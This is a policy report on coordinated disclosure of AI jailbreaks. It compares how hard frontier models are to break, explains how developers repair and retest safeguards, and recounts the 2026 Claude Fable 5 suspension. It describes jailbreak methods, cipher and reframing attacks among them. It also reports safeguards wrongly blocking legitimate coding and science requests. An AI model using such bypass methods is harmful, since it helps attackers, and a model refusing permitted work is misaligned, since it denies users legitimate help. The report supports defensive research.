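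A better test would be for UK AISI to send the channel a jailbreak that it knows works on three companies' models, without telling the intake staff which three. It could then time how long the staff took to reproduce the jailbreak, identify the companies and warn them. Repeating the test with reports from foreign researchers would show whether the staff handle them the same way.

The agencies should also record every restriction they impose and whether later tests showed that weaker models could already do the same thing. If the tests often showed this, the reporting channel would be leading agencies to overreact. An independent inspector could look for hoarding by choosing past reports at random and asking the developers when they first heard of the findings. If the inspector checked 30 reports and found none withheld, the true rate of withholding could still be as high as about 10 per cent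 under the 3/n rule, so the checks would have to continue for years.

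## How hard it is to break the best-protected models

How hard dangerous jailbreaks are to find affects both how many a reporting channel receives and how strong the case is for keeping them secret. That case is weak if anyone can find the same jailbreak in an afternoon.

In published tests, some testers broke one of the best-protected models in 15 minutes, while others had no success in thousands of hours. Much of the difference comes from which company's model they attacked, but two teams have also got opposite results on the same model.

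### Anthropic's 1,736 hours

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests the safeguard classifiers that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier that needs very little compute reads the model's activations as it writes and sends about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Attackers had beaten an older version, which checked answers separately from questions, by having the model reply in code words that looked innocent without the question.

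Participants in a bounty programme tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get all eight answered in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts, and none found a universal jailbreak. The best attack, which took 30 hours to find, got six or seven answers.

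If every hour were equally likely to produce a universal jailbreak, the 3/n rule would imply that testers like these need at least about 580 hours on average to find one. But people build on what they have learned, so a hundred people who each give up after an afternoon provide less evidence than a few who persist.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that serious findings became rarer. In 695,000 attempts on the older system, participants found 13 attacks that got it to answer more than five questions, and four of these were universal. But the single finding in 198,000 attempts on the new system is too little to establish an improvement. At the old rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

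Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version without finding a universal jailbreak, according to a footnote in the paper. Expert testers outside the programme did find some, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Fable 5 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It said that UK AISI, the US government, private firms and its own staff had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before the June 2026 launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak by the time of the suspension. The statement gives only the combined hours, not how long UK AISI spent or what access it had. Anthropic was also defending its product against the government at the time, though it said someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

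### Six hours at UK AISI

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, probably describes the same comparison as a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance, and Davies, who works at the institute, credits the improvement to engineering.

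UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

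OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives more detail about UK AISI's universal jailbreaks of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found them in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and each classifier's result in real time. A real attacker sees only that the request was blocked and has to guess which safeguard blocked it and why.

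The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model as good at hacking as before, but some jailbreaks make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found two attacks that got past Anthropic's older classifiers but cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent respectively, so an attacker using either would have had much weaker help.

OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of a set of hacking tasks using the best jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without one. With blocking on, the jailbreak let it solve 10 per cent at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. A large automated search and a few skilled people can evidently find different weaknesses.

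### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI's test results are easier to compare because it used the same attacks on every model. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, public code and online forums. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester put together another 500. The team sent the attacks through the interfaces that the companies sell to software developers.

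Each attack had to work on harmful requests in at least one of five areas, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Testing every attack in full would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each one on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of an area's requests.

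| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok. For cyber requests alone, finding a universal attack by random search cost about $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results. Such costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

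The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on the cost of random search, not the price of a known jailbreak. Skilled people may find a jailbreak for less. If a tester charges $200 an hour and breaks GPT-5.6 Sol in ten hours, the jailbreak costs $2,000.

Timm and colleagues probably undercounted universal jailbreaks. On 600 replies that people had also labelled, their automated judge marked 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes but missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. At those rates, an attack that worked on 80 per cent of requests would score about 62 per cent and would not count as universal. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak might score below 75 per cent. The expert's attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but some of that apparent improvement may be due to the judge's errors. The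 zeros for Claude and GPT are harder to explain this way, because earlier versions of both rarely gave harmful answers in preliminary runs.

However, Anthropic and OpenAI may have had an advantage. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, describes critical weaknesses that FAR.AI's testers found in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and how they worked with both companies to reduce the risks. Both companies therefore already had a chance to prepare for the kind of attack FAR.AI favours.

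DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, did worst. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked it in May through DeepSeek's own service. It refused every harmful request when asked plainly, but three attacks, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work, succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of requests in every area. The quickest, an old public jailbreak, needed only the user's prompt. The other two used controls that DeepSeek gives its developer customers, such as the ability to write the system prompt or the start of the model's reply.

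### GPT-6 and other newer models

FAR.AI ran these tests before GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so its July ranking may no longer hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests some caution about scores of this kind. OpenAI tests the model without the classifiers that protect the real product, so the product should be harder to break than the score implies. But the fixed set of attacks came from programs instructed to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on it. OpenAI took half of the attacks from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar ones. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that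 adapt over a conversation.

These results are good evidence that the model itself has improved, but they don't show how long a skilled outsider would need to get past the whole product, which UK AISI measured for GPT-5.5.

### Why the results seem to conflict

| Model | Testers | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | bounty participants | 1,736 hours in total | all eight weapons questions, in at least half the usual detail | none found |
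| Claude Fable 5 | UK AISI, the US government, private firms and Anthropic | thousands of hours in total | a bypass that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities | none found |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | 6 hours | every malicious cyber request OpenAI flagged | found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI, with inside information | often a few hours | a universal cyber jailbreak | found in every round |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | FAR.AI, with customer access | 1,500 prepared attacks | at least 75 per cent of requests in one area | none found |
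| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | FAR.AI, with customer access | 15 to 150 minutes per attack | share of harmful requests answered | 98 to 100 per cent |

UK AISI broke both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI broke neither. FAR.AI probably failed mainly because it prepared its attacks in advance and never adapted them to the model's responses, whereas a person can learn from each refusal. It also didn't use automated attacks that adapt to their target, such as the one UK AISI announced in February 2026, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Inside information also helped UK AISI, at least with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times before FAR.AI tested it at the end of June, so the two teams may have faced different defences.

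The subject of the requests also affects how hard a model is to break. Anthropic's bounty covered weapons, while UK AISI's jailbreaks of the two GPT models were for hacking, where developers find it harder to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous biology but only 80.6 per cent of the dangerous cyber activity.

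Whether a jailbreak counts as "universal" can also depend on the definition. One that gets answers to seven of eight questions fails Anthropic's test, but the same share would pass FAR.AI's. For an answer to count, Anthropic required less detail than an unprotected model would give, while FAR.AI's judge looked for at least half the items on a list of harmful content. Neither standard shows whether an answer is accurate enough to help anyone.

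Readers also can't compare 1,736 hours with six, because the first figure adds up everyone's work, including that of people who made no progress, while the second is the time one successful attack took. If 100 people had shared Anthropic's 1,736 hours equally, each would have spent about 17 hours, just over half the time the best attack took.

The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. The 13 serious findings on Anthropic's older system amount to 0.002 per cent of attempts, but four of them were universal jailbreaks, each of which got the system to answer every test question. Because an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, the rate per attempt makes the system look better protected than it was.

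Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers consistently find ways around safeguards. The measurements support this for skilled teams, but also show that the best-protected products now resist the public techniques that still break Grok and Gemini. A rule designed for one group of models may therefore work badly for the other. Many other people could find a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that cost $58, while a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could well be the only one in existence.

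### What stronger safeguards cost ordinary users

Developers could stop nearly all jailbreaks by refusing nearly everything, so a safeguard's strength must be judged alongside its effect on harmless requests. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic's new classifiers flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38 per cent for the first version, but their rebuilt version of the older system flagged only 0.073 per cent. The larger reduction was in computing, where the new system added only 3.5 per cent as much overhead as the old one.

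An average over all users also doesn't show which users are refused most. Most people never ask about pathogens, but a virologist may do so all day. If such specialists sent one request in 1,000 and received every refusal, an overall refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean that half of their requests were refused. Refusals are surely less concentrated than that, but Cunningham and colleagues did find that the small classifier flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the larger ones did.

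Users of Claude Fable 5 complained that its safeguards were too broad. Anthropic also keeps their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that it has lost some goodwill with customers over this policy.

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that this inconveniences legitimate users. Those users can send a blocked prompt to a less capable model instead. In OpenAI's test, the model itself wrongly refused 1.1 per cent of harmless biology questions, compared with 8.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, but it also gave slightly more unsafe answers to dangerous ones. OpenAI therefore relies more on the surrounding classifiers to stop unsafe answers.

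Astra's extra checks can interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may have to review an action before the task continues, but a task run through the developer interface stops. OpenAI gives professionals more freedom through trusted access programmes. Individual security researchers can apply by verifying their identity, but the biology programme is for organisations, so a biologist working alone has no obvious way to apply.

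### A test that would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the time skilled outsiders need to find their first universal jailbreak, measured the same way for every developer. An independent body could recruit experienced testers, assign them to products at random, and give them ordinary customer accounts and the same unpublished requests. It would define success beforehand, have specialists check the models' answers, and publish every tester's results, including the failures.

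Suppose ten people each have up to 100 hours to attack one product, and four succeed, after 20, 35, 60 and 85 hours. The ten have spent 800 hours in total, so the product takes about 200 hours of skilled work per jailbreak. If another product takes two hours, the public can compare them without reconciling two companies' definitions. A second group with inside information could show how much that information speeds up the work. The body should also send each product harmless requests from working biologists and security staff, so that no company could score well by refusing everything.

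The time to the first success would show whether jailbreaks are hard to find, but not how many there are. To estimate the number, the testers could split into two teams, work separately and compare their findings. If each team found ten jailbreaks and both teams found five of the same ones, a standard estimate would put the total at 10 × 10 / 5, or 20. If they had only one in common, the estimate would be 100. The true number would probably be higher than the estimate, because both teams would tend to find the easy ones.

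If a model had 20 jailbreaks, its developer could hope to fix most of them, and anyone who found one should assume that somebody else may already have it. If it had thousands, fixing one would hardly slow an attacker down. To count them, testers would first have to agree on when two jailbreaks are the same, which is one of the problems that led Google to leave jailbreaks out of its bounty.

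## Whether reported flaws are fixed and stay fixed

A count of a model's jailbreaks would show how much its developer has to fix, but not whether the developer fixes it. An embargo makes sense only if the developer uses the time to fix the product.

### What a fix consists of

A jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line of code, so the developer has to choose what to change. The times below are rough estimates because developers rarely say how long fixes take.

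| Fix | Rough time | What it can break | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts | minutes to days | the work of anyone banned by mistake, including testers | new accounts |
| Blocking a pattern of text | hours | harmless requests that contain the pattern | reworded versions |
| Limiting access | hours | the work of everyone who loses access | attackers who still qualify |
| Retraining a classifier | days to weeks | harmless requests that resemble the attack | variants unlike the training examples |
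| Retraining the model | weeks to months | answers on unrelated subjects | forms of request that the training didn't cover |

Banning users works better against people who develop a jailbreak than against people who copy one. Developing a universal jailbreak can set off many warnings, as UK AISI found at OpenAI, but pasting in a finished prompt may set off one or none. Retraining the model is the slowest fix and not always the most thorough. When Anthropic tried it against many-shot jailbreaking, the attack still worked with a longer prompt.

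Developers can start with a quick, crude fix and replace it later. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for all users on 12 June 2026, the day the government's order arrived, and restored it on 1 July with a retrained classifier.

### What the Fable 5 repair cost

The new classifier targets the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported and whose seriousness Anthropic disputed. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the output in the remaining cases may be too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic announced the result 18 days after the suspension. Training the classifier probably took less time, because that period included talks with the government and a review of the evidence. But Anthropic couldn't sell its best model until the dispute ended, and few jailbreak reports put a company under that much pressure.

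The repair also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's classifiers already blocked some requests that were probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin, and the repair made them block more. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the user still gets help, but of somewhat lower quality.

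Anthropic didn't say how much more often this happens. Even a small increase would matter to programmers, because a coding agent can send hundreds of requests a day. If it sends 400 and the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5 per cent, the programmer gets two more interruptions a day. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats. Several repairs could therefore make a product noticeably worse, unless the developer also undoes the unnecessary blocks.

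### Learning to block a class of attacks

Google's reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme was that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Research on fast repairs gives some grounds to doubt this. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They used six known attack strategies, including many-shot jailbreaking, gradual escalation and requests written in cipher. Their most successful method worked as follows:

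1. Take one successful example of each strategy.
2. Have a language model summarise how the example works and write similar attacks on other harmful topics, about 1,000 for each strategy.
3. Train a classifier that reads users' prompts on these attacks, mixed with harmless requests.
4. Set the classifier's threshold so that it refuses harmless requests about as often as before.
5. Test it on new attacks of the same kind, then on altered versions that the training didn't include.

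The share of test attacks that worked fell by 99.6 per cent for the familiar kinds and 93.6 per cent for the altered ones, on average across GPT-4o and two small open models. Writing more variants from each example helped a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to filter out the attacks. After one example, the patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered ones. The cipher attacks suggest why, since the examples used a letter-shifting cipher or numeric character codes and the altered versions used Morse code. A pattern that matches strings of numbers won't match dots and dashes, but a classifier may learn to treat encoding itself as suspicious.

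The difference between a 99.6 and a 93.6 per cent reduction matters a lot to an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a jailbreak originally worked on half of all independent tries. A 99.6 per cent reduction leaves a success rate of 0.2 per cent, so 100 tries have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one success. A 93.6 per cent reduction leaves 3.2 per cent, which raises that chance to about 96 per cent, so the developer has stopped casual users but not someone who is willing to alter the attack and repeat it.

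The experiment also favoured the defence because the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, while a real attacker can study the repaired product and adapt to it. Adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences tested in 2025, so the 93.6 per cent figure is probably optimistic for a determined attacker. The measured disruption to harmless users was small, but the harmless requests came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic's repair, which dealt with hacking, disrupted harmless use more noticeably.

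Google is right that nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness quickly, but that doesn't justify turning reports away. A developer can often block a reported technique within weeks while the longer work continues. Fast repair makes outside reports more valuable, since one good example may be enough to train on. Peng and colleagues assumed the developer would later notice successful jailbreaks in its own records, but a report helps most when the developer has missed them.

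### Reports that led to repairs

The best-documented repairs came when government testers worked closely with developers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI submitted more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its usage policy, and training its classifiers further on particular weaknesses. OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found as a test set for its monitoring system.

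UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week between May and August 2025. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Its conclusion matters more than OpenAI's own opinion because its team had broken the earlier versions.

Anthropic had a similar arrangement with UK AISI and CAISI. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that the two government bodies attacked several versions of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide requests in ciphers, and Anthropic responded by changing the system's architecture as well as its filters. NIST also credits the testing with concrete security improvements at both companies.

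The non-profit FAR.AI also got a quick repair. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it got past all of the real-time safeguards on an unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI mitigated the problem before release. FAR.AI then kept the details private for a disclosure period. In all these cases the testers already had a working relationship with the company, and in most the company was about to launch a model. These cases show that developers can repair jailbreaks, but not that they do so when the report comes from someone they don't know.

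### Jailbreaks that survived

If a developer doesn't fix a flaw, it can carry over to the next model. Struppek and colleagues broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 15 minutes with a jailbreak that had been written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted on social media. They used it unchanged, and it worked on every harmful request they tried.

DeepSeek could have tried to block the old prompt, even though nobody can repair downloaded copies of its models. It could have trained the new model on the prompt before release. The researchers also attacked V4-Pro through the company's own service, where even a simple text filter could have stopped an unchanged prompt. Publicity doesn't always produce a fix, at least when the developer feels little pressure.

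A jailbreak can also return after a developer says it is gone. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) notified most of the affected companies about the Inception jailbreak on 6 March 2025 and published its notice 50 days later. X, which then ran Grok, had 17 days' warning. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services to prevent Inception and the other jailbreak in the notice. The only company statement in the notice is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture. The entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X are marked "unknown", so readers can't tell which companies changed their services or what they changed.

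iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), which draws on an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that a researcher tried Inception on Claude again in November 2026 and that the same prompts worked, although Anthropic had marked the problem "resolved". The researcher says the company didn't answer emails about it. This is one person's account, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the original fix was too narrow or a later update undid it. In either case, rerunning the old prompts on each new version should have caught the problem.

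Other entries suggest that Claude's case isn't unusual. 0DIN (2025) received a low-severity jailbreak in March 2025 and published it that November. Its list of affected models includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both came out after publication. Their developers almost certainly had time to fix the jailbreak, but they may have considered it too minor.

A safeguard also protects a model only where it is running. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de*, reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months on platforms used by its human contractors. Retraining those filters would have made no difference there. A developer therefore needs to test a repair through every route into the model, including its website, its developer interface and any internal tools.

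### One jailbreak sent to many companies

Barton-Cooper's experience shows how differently companies can treat the same finding. On 9 September 2025, while building a tool to generate training data for AI monitors, Barton-Cooper noticed that one of the tool's prompts could be turned into a universal jailbreak. Turning it into one took two or three hours. After about three more days of testing, the jailbreak worked on three of the four leading models tried.

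Barton-Cooper began contacting developers that month through official channels or, where none existed, personal contacts. He emailed xAI in October and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention, which most people who find flaws can't do. Some companies fixed the jailbreak, but others released new models on which it still worked.

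Barton-Cooper later ran the same prompt on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 harmful requests. With reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered all of them and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 answered none. Google's models improved more slowly, from 96 per cent of requests answered by Gemini 2.5 Pro to 34 per cent by Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's models didn't improve, with V3.2 answering 98 per cent and V4-Pro 99 per cent.

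A lower figure on a newer model may be the result of general improvements to safeguards rather than a response to the report. A developer that never replies may still have acted on the report. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to break in autumn 2025, but in later tests it answered only 11 per cent of the requests, and Grok 4.5 answered almost none. The company may have used the report without acknowledging it, or strengthened its safeguards for some other reason. A finder who gets no reply can't tell which, and so can't judge whether it is safe to publish.

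OpenAI handles ordinary software vulnerabilities more predictably and aims to acknowledge reports of them within three business days. An acknowledgement alone doesn't make anyone safer, but a finder who hasn't received one after a week knows to look for a coordinator.

### Testing a fix on new variants

A developer who tests a repair only on the reported prompt can't tell whether it fixes the general flaw or just filters that prompt's text. Anthropic's 99 per cent figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and doesn't measure how well the classifier would stop an altered version of that technique.

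A better test would use four sets of requests. The first would repeat the original prompts to check whether the fix works at all. The second would use reworded prompts, new topics and unfamiliar encodings to check how far the fix extends, and should be written by people who did not train the classifier. The third would combine the technique with others, since safeguards that stop each technique separately may miss the combination. The fourth would contain harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as ordinary debugging, to measure how often they are wrongly blocked.

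Suppose a repaired product blocks all 300 of the original prompts but only 270 of 300 new variants. The first result suggests a failure rate below about 1 per cent, and the second a rate of around 10 per cent. An attacker who knows the product has changed will try variants, so the second figure is more useful for deciding whether to end the embargo.

The automatic re-testing that Cattell and colleagues proposed should include these variants. As The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so a test result may become outdated. An adjustment that reduces false alarms for programmers could reopen an old jailbreak without anyone noticing.

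### How long an embargo should last

Nobody has enough data to choose the best embargo length for jailbreaks. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline and the common 90-day deadline come from ordinary software, where developers often take longer than that to fix flaws. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Developers had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately remained unfixed. Developers may have fixed those five sooner because they were public, or the firm may have waited for fixes before publishing.

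OpenAI sets no disclosure deadline by default when it reports bugs in other people's software, because it expects its models to find more complex bugs that take longer to repair. This is considerate towards volunteers who maintain free software. A large company that receives a jailbreak report has less need for extra time, and an open-ended embargo would let it postpone the fix indefinitely.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish how long fixes take for each model. Those figures would help to set a deadline if they included the reports that developers never fixed. Consider two invented sets of 100 reports:

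| | Fixed by day 45 | Fixed by day 90 | Still not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80 | 85 | 15 |
| Developer B | 40 | 90 | 10 |

Extending an embargo from 45 to 90 days gives developer A time for five more repairs but keeps 15 unrepaired jailbreaks secret for another 45 days. The same extension gives developer B time for 50 more repairs, so it is much easier to defend. If A published only the average time for its completed repairs, readers wouldn't learn about the 15 jailbreaks it hadn't fixed.

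Repair time should be measured from when the developer receives the report to when the fix passes a test on new variants. If the jailbreak returns, that should be recorded too. Separate repair times for each type of fix would also help, because a jailbreak that needs only a classifier update doesn't justify an embargo long enough to retrain a model.

Fixing a jailbreak at several companies takes longer than fixing it at one. If three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of finishing within 45 days, and their work is independent, the chance that all three finish in time is only about 51 per cent. A coordinator could extend the deadline for a company that shows progress and refuse an extension to one that hasn't replied. For a dangerous jailbreak, the coordinator could name the unrepaired product on the original date without releasing the prompt.

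## Who decides how serious a finding is

A coordinator can treat a dangerous jailbreak differently from a minor one only if somebody has decided how serious each is. Software security has an imperfect scale for this, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but in June 2026 AI developers and governments had no shared scale for jailbreaks. That month Amazon, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about one finding, and all users of Claude Fable 5 lost access to it for almost three weeks.

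### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was available only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. President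 Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it cut off all its customers. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

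The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with its retrained classifier. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is a strong word here, because the government's own executive order, signed that same month, rules out compulsory licences.

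### Four accounts of one report

The administration feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. One official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated, and said there would have been no order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials seem to have seen the order as temporary. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the hope was that Anthropic would fix the flaw and Fable would return to general release, as quoted in Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

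Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon didn't confirm that it had tested Fable. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from a suspension, so it is less likely to have exaggerated the finding to hurt a rival. Nobody has said publicly whether Amazon took the report to Anthropic before calling officials, so it is unclear whether Anthropic got the private warning that coordinated disclosure is supposed to provide.

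Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the evening of the order, that the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. But Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was behind the order. It said the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law, but thought that withdrawing models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

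The most detailed account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had sent her the paper for an opinion, and she believes she is the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with published vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. When they asked the models to fix the code instead, Fable complied, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

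Moussouris concluded that the safeguards hadn't been bypassed, because finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix is what defenders do every day. More than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine. Their letter is good evidence of how much defenders value these models, but weak evidence about the jailbreak, because the signatories hadn't read the paper.

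Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, though Willison (2026) quotes her telling The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her. Her comments also give the administration some support. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails" to make the underlying Mythos model find vulnerabilities, and that the test scripts could become proof-of-concept code, which shows that an attack works. Fable had refused one request and then done much the same work when asked differently. Many jailbreaks work this way, even if the second request was one that any programmer might make.

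She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's retrained classifier did block the technique, but it raised more false alarms, so her second prediction was right.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

The strongest evidence that the finding was minor is a comparison that Anthropic ran itself and published on 30 June. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable identified in Amazon's report. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

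Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published a repeat of this comparison. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That finding is about how hard the safeguards are to get past, not how much this technique helped an attacker. The comparison's result is still plausible, because the vulnerabilities were simple by all accounts and anyone with the report, including the government, could easily have exposed a false claim about GPT-5.5.

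But the comparison can't show how much the technique could have done. If Fable and a weaker model both find all 20 of 20 easy bugs, the test is too easy to separate them. On 20 hard bugs, the weaker model might find 2 while the jailbroken Fable finds either 3 or 18, and only 18 would be alarming. Amazon's researchers used published vulnerabilities, which models may remember from training, and flaws they had planted themselves. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but in its account it didn't describe any trial of the technique on harder code.

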